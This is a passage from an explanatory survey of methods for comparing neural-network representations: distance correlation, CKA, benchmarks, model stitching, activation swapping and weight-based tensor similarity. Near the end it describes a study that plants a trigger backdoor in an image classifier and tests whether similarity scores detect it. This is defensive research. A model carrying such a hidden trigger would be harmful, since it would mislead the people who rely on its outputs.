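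*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by changing the images. The method starts with a target image, such as a cat, and an image from another class, such as a toucan. An algorithm gradually alters the toucan image until it produces the same activations as the cat image in the first network's last hidden layer. If that network relies only on tails to recognize cats, the result should be a toucan with a cat's tail. The researchers then show the rebuilt images to both networks and calculate how similar the networks' activations are. If the second network relies on ears, its activations will not match the first network's, because the rebuilt image has no cat ears.

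Across nine network designs, linear CKA averaged 0.67 on ordinary ImageNet photographs but was much lower on the rebuilt images. It rose when the networks had been trained to resist adversarial attacks, small changes to an image designed to cause mistakes. Jones and colleagues concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations. At about the same time, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues proposed a similar method, also using linear CKA, in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022).

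*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the work with four similarity scores and three training datasets. More robust networks were more alike on rebuilt images, whichever dataset they were trained on. On ordinary images, this held clearly only for networks trained on the full ImageNet dataset. For networks trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, only a score based on nearest neighbours rose reliably with robustness.

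Their example images suggest that the low similarity scores of ordinary networks should be read with caution. The image rebuilt from an ordinary network looks almost identical to the starting image, so the algorithm has matched the activations of the target, a cat, through changes that people can hardly see. A second network may not respond to those changes, even if both networks use the same features, such as ears and tails, in real photographs. Small changes have less effect on robust networks, so the algorithm has to add visible parts of the cat, which other networks are more likely to recognise. Some of the rise in similarity with robustness may come from this difference in the rebuilt images.

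These studies compared last hidden layers and didn't use distance correlation, but the method would also work for a heatmap. Each row, representing one layer of the first network, would need its own set of images rebuilt to match that layer's activations, and the second network would have to process every set. Swapping the networks could change the map, because the images would then keep the features that the second network uses.

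## Whether the scores track how networks behave

If networks with similar layers also behave alike, a heatmap can help predict behaviour. Researchers test this by collecting many networks, measuring how differently the two networks in each pair behave, and checking whether pairs with higher similarity scores behave more alike.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt argue in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) that a good score should vary with changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) but not with other changes (specificity). The earlier comparison of two networks' seventh layers tested specificity, and weighted canonical correlation failed that test.

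Researchers tested sensitivity by deleting principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. They then trained a simple classifier on what remained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. For each score, they found how many components they had to delete before the layer differed more from the original than the same layer differs between two networks trained from different random seeds.

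| Score | Components deleted by that point | Classifier accuracy, originally 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so CKA did not detect the loss of more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Ding and colleagues did not test distance correlation, but it may share this weakness because, like CKA, it depends mainly on the largest components.

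They then turned the idea into a general procedure:

1. Collect representations that vary in some respect, such as seed or depth.
2. Take the one with the highest accuracy as the reference.
3. For each of the others, compute the accuracy gap and the dissimilarity to the reference.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the gaps and the dissimilarities.

A rank correlation (here Spearman's) compares only the order of the values, so dCor and dCor² always give the same result. The correlation is 1 if the two orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

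CKA scores tracked behavior well when the representations came from different depths, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 on two language tasks. They tracked it less well across 100 copies of BERT that differed only in the seed for fine-tuning. For these, the correlation was 0.46 on test sentences designed to defeat a common shortcut, where the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

The hardest language task used 100 smaller BERT models, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. It tested whether the scores tracked accuracy on unusual sentences involving antonyms or numbers. The best correlation of any score was 0.24 for antonyms and 0.12 for numbers. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little between models, or that two sources of randomness are harder to account for than one.

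### Six tests of 24 scores

A larger benchmark includes distance correlation. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, compared 24 similarity scores on 14 network designs and seven datasets. Four designs process graphs, such as networks of papers that cite one another, three process language and seven process images. The benchmark has six tests:

| Test | What a good score should do |
|---|---|
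| Accuracy difference | Be higher for two seeds with similar accuracy |
| Output difference | Be higher for two seeds that give similar answers to each input |
| Random labels | Separate networks by the share of random labels in their training data |
| Shortcuts | Separate networks by how reliably an added clue gave away the label in training |
| Augmentation | Separate networks by how much their training inputs were altered |
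| Nearby layers | Be higher for layers that are close together in one network |

The first two tests normally use ten seeds, which make 45 pairs. The benchmark measures output difference in two ways. One is the share of inputs on which the two networks give different top answers. The other is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares all the probabilities in their answers. If p and q are the two networks' probabilities for one input and m is their average, it is

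JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

summed over the possible answers and then averaged over inputs. All the output results below use this measure. The signs are set so that a positive correlation means that more similar representations go with more similar behaviour.

The next three tests use groups of five networks. The result of each test is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every pair from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. Random scores would give an area of about 0.29 with three groups and 0.44 with two.

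The table gives distance correlation's result on one network design per domain, with its rank among the 24 scores in brackets. Tied scores share the best rank.

| Test | GraphSAGE, photo-sharing graph | BERT, film reviews | ResNet-18, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.42 (1st) | −0.10 (14th) | 0.31 (2nd) |
| Output difference | 0.43 (9th) | 0.51 (3rd) | 0.26 (5th) |
| Random labels | 0.43 (14th) | 0.59 (7th) | 1.00 (1st) |
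| Shortcuts | 1.00 (1st) | 0.39 (11th) | 1.00 (1st) |
| Augmentation | 0.79 (8th) | 0.62 (1st) | 0.83 (7th) |
| Nearby layers | 0.99 (6th) | 0.98 (6th) | 0.97 (1st) |

Across all the tests, distance correlation had the second-best median rank for language and images and the third-best for graphs. No other score was in the top three in all three domains. CKA came first for language but eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation for language models, and scores based on nearest neighbours for images and graphs.

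Distance correlation succeeds most clearly in the shortcut test for images. The researchers added a small coloured dot to each training image, and for some groups of networks the dot's colour usually or always matched the class. They then compared the networks on test images with randomly coloured dots. A network that relies on the dot should arrange these images differently from one that relies on the object. Distance correlation separated the groups perfectly for 11 of the 14 combinations of image network and dataset. It did much worse with BERT on film reviews, where it scored 0.39, not far above the 0.29 expected by chance.

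A poor result can also reflect a faulty assumption in the test. On random labels, 14 of the 24 scores had results between 0.42 and 0.46 for GraphSAGE, although the scores work in very different ways. The assumption is that networks trained on equally random labels will resemble one another. But each seed had its own random labels, so the networks had to memorise different labels.

### Nearby and distant layers

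The test of nearby layers bears most directly on heatmaps, because it checks whether scores fall with distance from the diagonal when a network is compared with itself. For layers in the order i ≤ j < k ≤ l, it requires

score(i, l) ≤ score(j, k)

so an outer pair of layers should never score higher than a pair that lies between them. Distance correlation met this condition in at least 96% of comparisons for every language model, and in at least 90% for every image network trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

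The exceptions were some of the graph networks and some ResNets trained on the small images of CIFAR-100. For ResNet-18, the condition held in 95% of comparisons on ImageNet-100 but only 65% on CIFAR-100. It also held in 65% of the CIFAR-100 comparisons under CKA and representational similarity analysis, so the geometry may not have changed steadily from layer to layer. It held in 100% of them under a different score, which is based on the directions each layer uses and not on how strongly it uses them.

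This test doesn't show that layers at matching depths in two networks correspond, because it never compares two networks.

### Accuracy and outputs across seeds

Distance correlation tracks differences in outputs more reliably than differences in accuracy. Each of the benchmark's two tests covers 30 combinations of design and dataset.

| Target | Positive and significant at the 5% level | Negative |
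|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 8 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Output difference | 16 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

These significance levels overstate the evidence because they were calculated as if the pairs were independent. With ten networks, each one appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so a single unusual network can create a correlation. Shuffling network identities instead of individual pairs would give a fairer test.

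The results for accuracy vary widely even within one domain. On film reviews, the correlation for accuracy was −0.10 for BERT and 0.49 for SmolLM2, an open language model with 1.7 billion weights, while the correlations for outputs were 0.51 and 0.57. The ten BERT models came from different original training runs, whereas the SmolLM2 models shared one and differed only in fine-tuning. Ding and colleagues also found accuracy harder to track when both kinds of seed varied.

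In image networks trained on ImageNet-100, distance correlation scores correlated with accuracy at 0.31 for ResNet-18 and −0.21 for VGG-19, an older convolutional network. On CIFAR-100 both signs reversed, to −0.23 and 0.40, so neither design showed a consistent relation across the two datasets.

### Are accuracy gaps a fair target?

One objection to the accuracy test is that two networks can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. If both are right on 90% of inputs, they may still disagree on up to 20%. A score that detects this disagreement will look wrong because the test compares it with the accuracy gap, which is zero. Ding and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing every network with the most accurate one. ReSi compares all pairs, including pairs of weak networks that may have similar accuracy but little else in common.

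Accuracy gaps between seeds can also be too small to measure well. The accuracies of Li and colleagues' four seeds differed by at most 0.19 percentage points. With 50,000 test photographs, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.22 points, so a different set of photographs could easily have changed the seeds' order.

This kind of noise limits how closely any score can track measured gaps in accuracy. Suppose true accuracies and measurement errors are both normally distributed, and errors make up half of the variance in measured accuracy. Even a score that matched the true gaps exactly would then correlate with the measured gaps at only about 0.46.

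The ImageNet-100 results look much like noise. Across all the scores and image networks, Klabunde and colleagues report 164 correlations with accuracy differences, of which 12 are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about eight, and four of the 12 are negative. ResNet-18's 0.31 is one of the eight significant positive correlations, so it is weak evidence for distance correlation, and VGG-19's −0.21 is also weak evidence against it.

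The objection is weaker when accuracy varies a lot between seeds, as it did where CKA reached 0.46 on the sentences designed to defeat a shortcut. The objection also doesn't explain all of distance correlation's failures. When the target was output differences on ImageNet-100, 35 of the 164 correlations were significant, so there was more for the scores to detect. Distance correlation still reached significance for only one of the seven networks. The overlap between nearest neighbours reached it for four, but was significant in the wrong direction for a fifth network.

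### Merging several layers

The results for accuracy and outputs come from the last hidden layer alone. Khandait and Gerken tested whether combining layers works better, using the same trained networks. Their method, AD-DistCorr, is the whole-network score mentioned earlier, which treats each layer as one step of a random walk between inputs and multiplies the layers' matrices together. For a layer with double-centred distance matrix A, the matrix of the walk is

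P = J + αA

where J has 1/n in every cell and α is the largest multiplier that their formula allows while keeping every entry of P at zero or above.

The idea comes from alternating diffusion, a method for combining recordings of the same events from different sensors. It links two events strongly only if a third event is close to one of them in one sensor's recordings and close to the other in the next sensor's. This weakens patterns that only one sensor picks up. The theory assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. Khandait and Gerken acknowledge that layers don't meet this assumption, because each is computed from the one before.

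The random walk turns out not to affect the final score. The rows and columns of every A add up to zero, so multiplying A by J gives zero. For L layers, the product therefore simplifies to

P_L … P₂P₁ = J + (α_L … α₂α₁) A_L … A₂A₁

The final centring removes J, and the normalisation cancels the multipliers. If M is the product A_L … A₂A₁ for one network and N is the same product for the other, then

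AD-DistCorr = Σₖ Σₗ Mₖₗ Nₖₗ / √(Σₖ Σₗ Mₖₗ² × Σₖ Σₗ Nₖₗ²)

With one layer per network, this is the ordinary dCor². With more layers, multiplication exaggerates the strongest shared patterns. For example, a pattern that is twice as strong as another in each of five layers is 32 times as strong in the product. This may help when the main pattern matters for behaviour, but it may hurt when finer differences matter.

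The simplified formula also allows more layers than Khandait and Gerken's limit of eight. Multiplying the centred matrices directly and rescaling after each step would keep rounding errors from obscuring the part of the product that differs from J.

The table compares the plain and merged scores.

| Network and dataset | Target | Plain distance correlation | AD-DistCorr |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | Accuracy | −0.10 | 0.25 |
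| BERT, film reviews | Outputs | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| SmolLM2, film reviews | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| SmolLM2, film reviews | Outputs | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 | Accuracy | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet-100 | Accuracy | −0.21 | 0.19 |

The 0.74 for SmolLM2 is higher than any of the 24 original scores achieved on that test. But the gains on film reviews did not carry over to MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. There the merged score did worse than the plain one for all three language models, on both accuracy and outputs. For SmolLM2's outputs, the result was 0.13 with the plain score and −0.34 with the merged one.

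The choice of layers may explain part of the contrast. For BERT, Khandait and Gerken merged five layers spread through the network to track accuracy, but only the last two to track outputs. They say these kinds of choice worked best on film reviews. Layers were not chosen this way for the original 24 scores, so the comparison favours the merged score. They used the same layers for MNLI, so the MNLI results are a better guide to how the method performs on new data.

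Khandait and Gerken also tested only the CKA version of their method on the hardest language task from Ding and colleagues. Merging all eight layers raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers. These are Spearman correlations, although their table appears to swap the labels for the two kinds of rank correlation. The older figures, 0.23 and 0.12, are averages of eight correlations, one per layer. Averaging the eight similarity scores before calculating a single correlation would show how much of the gain comes from using more layers at once.

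### From one cell to a whole heatmap

ReSi's results for accuracy and outputs apply to a single corner cell of a heatmap, the one that compares the last hidden layers of two networks. They don't show whether a bright diagonal or a large block elsewhere predicts anything about behaviour. The film-review results suggest that different parts of the map may matter for different behaviours, but the failure on MNLI makes this uncertain.

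AD-DistCorr also can't be calculated from the scores in the heatmap's cells, because it multiplies the distance matrices within each network before comparing the networks.

A direct test would start from many networks of one design:

1. Draw a heatmap for every pair of networks. Average each cell with its mirror image across the diagonal, because the choice of which network supplies the rows is arbitrary.
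2. For each cell, calculate the rank correlation across pairs between its score and the difference in outputs.
3. Plot these correlations as a new map, which shows where similarity goes with similar behaviour.
4. Shuffle the identities of the networks in the output data and repeat, keeping the highest correlation from each shuffled map as a baseline.
5. Choose a cell or region, then test it on new networks and a second dataset.

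BERT has 12 blocks and an input layer, so its map would have 169 cells. Ten networks are too few to choose reliably among that many cells, so the last step is essential.

Both benchmarks compare networks that share a design, so even a successful test wouldn't show whether a bright cell between a ResNet and a vision transformer predicts that the two networks will give similar answers.

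## Whether similar layers mean the same computation

The benchmarks in the previous section test whether networks with similar layers give similar answers. Readers of a heatmap often want to draw the stronger conclusion that the networks reach their answers in the same way. The argument for this is that a computation is a sequence of intermediate states, so two networks that pass through matching states in the same order must be running the same algorithm.

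A perfect heatmap would partly support the claim that two networks perform the same computation. If the dCor between them were exactly 1 at layer 5 and again at layer 6, a shift, a rotation or reflection, and a rescaling would map each of these layers in one network onto its counterpart in the other. The step from layer 5 to layer 6 would therefore have the same effect in both networks, apart from the change of coordinates, but only on the probe inputs. The networks could still carry out that step differently, just as turning one face of a Rubik's cube clockwise once leaves the cube in the same state as turning it anticlockwise three times.

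The same algorithm can pass through different states. Two people may solve a Rubik's Cube by the same method, one starting with the white face and the other with the yellow. Their cubes will look different until both are solved.

Mutual information, which measures how much one layer's activations reveal about another's, doesn't show whether two layers perform the same computation either. If each layer produces a different activation pattern for every probe input, the pattern in one layer identifies the input and therefore the pattern in the other. Their mutual information is then the highest possible on those inputs, even if neither network is trained.

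### The same answers from different layers

The simplest network with a hidden layer multiplies its input x by one table of weights and the result by another, with nothing in between:

y = W₂W₁x

The hidden layer's activations are W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

so the network gives the same output for every input after its hidden activations change from W₁x to QW₁x. Distance correlation ignores the change if Q is a rotation, but the score can fall if Q stretches some directions more than others.

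In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every pair of weight tables that solves a given task in such a network. Many of these solutions allow almost any arrangement of the inputs in the hidden layer. In one example, the network had to place items in a hierarchy. The researchers chose weights that arranged the items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved the task perfectly.

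If a network's hidden activations and second weight matrix are as small as possible overall, the task determines the hidden layer completely, apart from rotations and reflections. Two such networks trained on the same data would have a dCor of 1. Minimising the two weight matrices instead also gives a unique arrangement, but generally a different one. A network of the first kind can therefore score below 1 with a network of the second kind even when both compute the same function.

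Braun and colleagues then asked why trained networks often do resemble one another. Good performance on new data doesn't require a particular arrangement, and neither does resistance to noise in the inputs. Resistance to noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X contains all the inputs, and only the solutions with small activations and weights minimise this sum. Training methods that favour small weights may therefore make networks more alike. On this account, a bright cell could reflect a shared preference for robust solutions as well as a shared task.

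The proofs cover only networks without nonlinear steps, but Braun and colleagues also tested an ordinary network with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits. They altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the network's answer for any training image. Because they made this change deliberately, the experiment shows what is possible, not what training usually produces.

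Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied networks that turn an input x into a list of activations f(x) and each possible answer y into a list g(y). The probability of an answer is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Many classifiers and language models compute their output probabilities this way. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their lists vary in enough directions, an invertible linear map turns one model's f(x) into the other's. That map can stretch some directions more than others, so even identical outputs don't guarantee a dCor of 1.

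Nearly identical outputs guarantee much less, as Nielsen and colleagues prove with a model whose inputs form one cluster for each answer. They rearrange the clusters to make a second model, moving each answer's list g(y) along with its cluster. Both models give the same top answer to every input but rank the other answers differently. Lengthening all the g(y) lists moves almost all the probability to the top answer, so the remaining differences hardly affect the outputs. In a simulation, lengthening the lists from 3 to 18 reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probabilities, from 0.89 to 0.0001. The clusters did not move, and the average canonical correlation between the two models never exceeded 0.001.

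Swapping clusters changes the distances only if some clusters are closer together than others. Ten clusters can all be the same distance apart in nine or more dimensions, and swapping them would then leave the distance matrix much the same.

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, whose last layer they had restricted to two dimensions. Trucks lay between cars and ships with one seed, and between cars and horses with another. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their outputs differed noticeably, with a divergence of about 1.1. The networks therefore show that similar performance can come with different representations, but they are weaker evidence about networks whose outputs nearly match. The theory also covers only the final representation, so it does not apply to heatmap cells that involve earlier layers.

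Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted data without decrypting it, is a more extreme example of the separation between representation and computation. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, use it to show that a system can carry out an ordinary computation through states designed to be unreadable. They add that the method is too slow for many practical uses, and that the extra computation such methods require may push networks towards simpler representations.

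### Similar layers with different uses

Conversely, networks with identical layers can compute different functions. For example, two networks could share the layer described earlier, which places four inputs at the corners of a square with activations (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,0), while one network outputs the first neuron and the other outputs the second. The layers have a dCor of 1, but the outputs are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 0, which have a dCor of 0. Both layers hold the same information, but each network uses a different half of it.

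In this case the difference would appear as a dark cell for the outputs. But it can be absent from a heatmap if the two neurons match on every probe input, because the outputs then match too. The networks would give different outputs only on an input where the neurons differ.

Trained networks can also look alike because one property of the inputs dominates the distances. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about the same input. One answer was a simple linear function of the input and the other was highly nonlinear. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the answers, the linear feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one for about 5%.

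They then used representational similarity analysis to compare networks trained on both questions with networks trained on one. The networks trained on both looked very similar to those trained on the easy question alone, and very different from those trained on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard question did not look particularly similar even to one another.

A calculation shows that distance correlation would have the same bias. In this example, a layer has one neuron for each feature, the features are independent, and the easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one. The table compares this layer with a layer that contains only one of the features, assuming a large sample.

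| Layer compared with the two-feature layer | dCor² | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Easy feature only | 0.97 | 0.995 |
| Hard feature only | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Distance correlation gives the hard feature slightly more weight than linear CKA does, but the heatmap cell would still be bright, and a reader could easily miss that one network does something the other can't.

Part of the imbalance between simple and hard features comes from the order of learning. Networks usually learn simple features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Another part comes from hard features having more than one possible representation. To tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on, for example, a network can divide the inputs in several ways, which produce different distances. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, the 2024 paper that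 reports these results, concludes that representational biases can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate how similar two systems are as algorithms.

The networks trained on both questions resemble the easy-only networks because they share the easy computation, so Lampinen and colleagues don't regard such comparisons as useless. But it would be a mistake to assume from this resemblance that the networks also share the rest of their computation.

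### One algorithm for modular addition, or two

Modular addition is a good test because researchers can write down the candidate algorithms. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a clock face p is 12, so 8 + 6 gives 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with p = 59 and concluded that the transformers learned two different algorithms.

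Both algorithms begin by placing each number on a circle. With w = 2πk/p for some whole number k, the number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa). The Clock algorithm then adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

All pairs (a, b) whose sums have the same remainder map to the same point on the circle. The network then compares this point with the point for each possible answer c, which gives c the score cos w(a + b − c).

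The Pizza algorithm instead averages the two points:

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The averages fill the inside of the circle. All pairs with the same remainder lie along one line through the centre, so the network has to work out which line the average is near. It can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for answer c is approximately

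|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor makes the network less confident when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k.

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed, so that it couldn't use attention to multiply. In the fixed-attention model, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the answer scores and the Clock formula about 75%. They also measured how similarly the scores responded to small changes in each input number's representation, since the Pizza algorithm requires the same response to both. This symmetry was 99% in the fixed-attention model and 33% in the standard one. The correct answer's score depended strongly on a − b only in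 the fixed-attention model.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that these are two algorithms. They grouped the neurons after attention by the circle they respond to. Within a group, the number a neuron receives before its nonlinear step is close to

cos(2πfa/p + φ) + cos(2πfb/p + φ′)

where f identifies the circle, and φ and φ′ shift the two waves. If φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, all the neurons in the group are mixtures of only two numbers, which are the coordinates of the Pizza average. The inputs then form a disc. If the shifts are independent, the group needs four numbers and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

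The researchers downloaded two of the 2023 networks, one labelled Clock and the other Pizza. In both, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the group the researchers examined, and the inputs formed nearly identical discs. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. A network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of adding their representations, formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the standard and fixed transformers use the same algorithm, and that the Clock circuit doesn't arise naturally in practice.

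The shared disc is strong evidence against a clean Clock circle at that layer, but weaker evidence that the whole computation is the same, because networks with similar states may still use different algorithms. The disc alone doesn't explain why only one of the networks responded symmetrically to its two inputs. The remaining variance, under 1%, could also matter, since Lampinen and colleagues found a network that relied on a feature with a small share of the variance.

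### What a heatmap could decide about modular addition

A distance correlation heatmap could distinguish the candidate shapes. The table gives approximate scores for ideal layers that use a single circle, with every pair of numbers as a probe input. "Circle" means the Clock algorithm's circle of sums.

| Layers compared | dCor² | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Disc and disc | 1 | 1 |
| Disc and torus | 0.70 | 0.71 |
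| Disc and circle | 0.13 | 0 |
| Torus and circle | 0.12 | 0 |

The cell would be dim if the standard network had a Clock circle where the fixed one had a disc, and bright if both had discs, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' results suggest, provided the networks use the same circle. Two networks can run the Pizza algorithm with different values of k, which places the numbers around the circle in a different order. Linear CKA between their discs would then be exactly 0, and dCor² would usually be low. The heatmap would make one algorithm look like two, much as the cubes of the white-first and yellow-first solvers look different.

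Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each circle separately and relabelling the numbers in a standard order. Both steps require knowing how the task works, which researchers rarely do for a large image or language model. A heatmap also doesn't show how the scores respond to a small change in one input, and that response was one of the main reasons for proposing two algorithms.

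### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. A researcher joins the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B with a simple trainable layer, usually a linear map, keeping everything else fixed. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) defines the stitching penalty as the joined network's error minus B's error.

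Stitching can ignore activations that the later layers don't need. If a layer gains 1,000 neurons with random outputs, CKA falls, but the stitch can discard them. The result can also depend on direction, since A's early layers may work in B even if B's don't work in A. Bansal and colleagues found that image classifiers trained from different seeds could be joined with error rising by at most 3 percentage points, even when CKA was low. Joining a trained network to untrained early layers increased error substantially, especially at later layers, so the stitch was not just learning the task.

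Successfully stitching two networks together doesn't show that they use the same information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to recognise background colours and another to recognise handwritten digits. They stitched the two networks together and tested the result on images in which each digit had its own background colour. The stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

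The colour network might have passed on some information about shape, so a further test replaced the digits with plain patches of colour, with each colour labelled as a digit. The digit network had an accuracy of 99.0% on ordinary digits, and the joined network reached 100% on the patches. Even random noise worked if it came in ten clusters, one per class. The stitch only has to map each cluster to activations that the later layers already classify as the right digit.

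The tests with plain patches and noise go beyond Bansal and colleagues' method because they train the stitch on a task that the digit network never learned. The first test doesn't go beyond that method, and it still misses the difference between colour and shape. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because a suitable map may exist that training didn't find.

Researchers have proposed stricter versions of stitching. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts training the stitch to solve the task with training it to match the second network's activations directly. Direct matching prevents the stitch from learning its own way to the right answer, but it brings back some of the sensitivity to unused activations. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the failures that Smith and colleagues found to the fact that ordinary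 stitching doesn't account for which changes each network ignores. For example, a colour network ignores a change of digit, and a digit network ignores a change of colour.

### Swapping activations

Model Alignment Search goes further by changing part of a network's state and checking whether its behaviour changes as expected. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, tested it mainly on small networks that read a series of symbols and then have to produce the same number of responses. The method has four steps:

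1. Learn a rotation for each network that separates the activations that affect its behaviour from the rest.
2. Run the two networks on different inputs.
3. Replace the relevant part of one network's activations with the relevant part of the other's, then undo the rotation.
4. Let the network continue, and check whether it now behaves as the other network would.

If the receiving network has counted three symbols and the other network has counted seven, a successful swap makes the receiving network produce seven responses. Training includes swaps in both directions and swaps between different inputs in the same network. Grant reports the accuracy for the less accurate direction.

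A bright heatmap cell can hide a difference in procedure, which swapping hidden states between networks sometimes reveals. Grant compared a recurrent network, which carries a running count from symbol to symbol, with a transformer that recomputes the count from the earlier symbols at each step. Their hidden states were fairly similar according to CKA and representational similarity analysis, but swaps between them worked poorly. Changing the transformer's state at one step has little lasting effect, because the transformer doesn't rely on that state to carry the count forward.

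Swapping is also more demanding than stitching. Between two recurrent networks, a stitch worked almost perfectly through only two dimensions, whereas the swaps needed about four. A stitch replaces the whole state, so it needs only one workable set of activations for each answer, while a swap has to work alongside whatever the receiving network already contains.

The researcher must know what should happen after each swap. This is simple for counting and much harder for open-ended text, although Grant also applied the method to versions of a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Swapping activations worked better between toxic versions than between toxic and non-toxic ones. Grant acknowledges that the learned rotation may still transfer some irrelevant activity.

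Lampinen and colleagues raise a broader objection to swap experiments. A swap tests only the part of the state that the experimenter chose, and a strong change to one part can overwhelm another that normally contributes. A successful swap can therefore show that two networks share one mechanism, but not that they share all of them.

### Comparing the weights

The checks so far all depend on a set of inputs, so they can miss behaviour that those inputs never trigger. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* by calculating a score called tensor similarity directly from the weights. The score works for networks that use multiplication in place of the usual nonlinear steps. Each output of such a network is a polynomial in the inputs, and its coefficients determine that output for every possible input.

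The coefficients can be far too numerous to write out, but the method compares them layer by layer without doing so. If A(x) and B(x) are the two networks' outputs, the result equals

E[A(x)·B(x)] / √(E‖A(x)‖² × E‖B(x)‖²)

where E is the average over inputs made of independent, normally distributed numbers. The score lies between −1 and 1. It equals 1 only if one network's output is a fixed positive multiple of the other's for every input.

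The researchers tested this with a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a network's answer when a particular signal appears. They first trained a network to read house numbers, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labelling those images 9. The network then answered 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, and its accuracy on ordinary test images was 81%. The table shows how clearly each comparison separated versions of the network saved before the backdoor from those saved after it. Each figure is the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between the groups.

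| Comparison | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Weights compared position by position | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the answer 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last comparison is the clearest but requires knowing about the diamond in advance. A heatmap drawn from ordinary images could easily fail to show the backdoor, because it includes none of the activations that the diamond produces.

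Tensor similarity doesn't show that two networks take the same steps, however. Suppose one network multiplies x₁ by x₂ directly, while another computes

¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The two networks compute the same polynomial, so their tensor similarity is 1. But the first has one hidden neuron and the second has two, and the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 0) give the same hidden activation in the first network and different ones in the second. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues want their score not to depend on how the computation is divided among neurons and layers, so it tests the overall function. Applying it to matching parts of two networks would reveal more about the intermediate steps, but someone would first have to decide which parts match.

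Averaging over random numbers also gives weight to inputs that look like noise, which a network may never encounter, so two networks could behave alike on every real photograph and still get a low score. The biggest obstacle is that the method only works on polynomial networks, which excludes most current models. The largest demonstration so far compared versions of a two-layer language model saved during training, so the method can't yet check a heatmap of two ordinary transformers.
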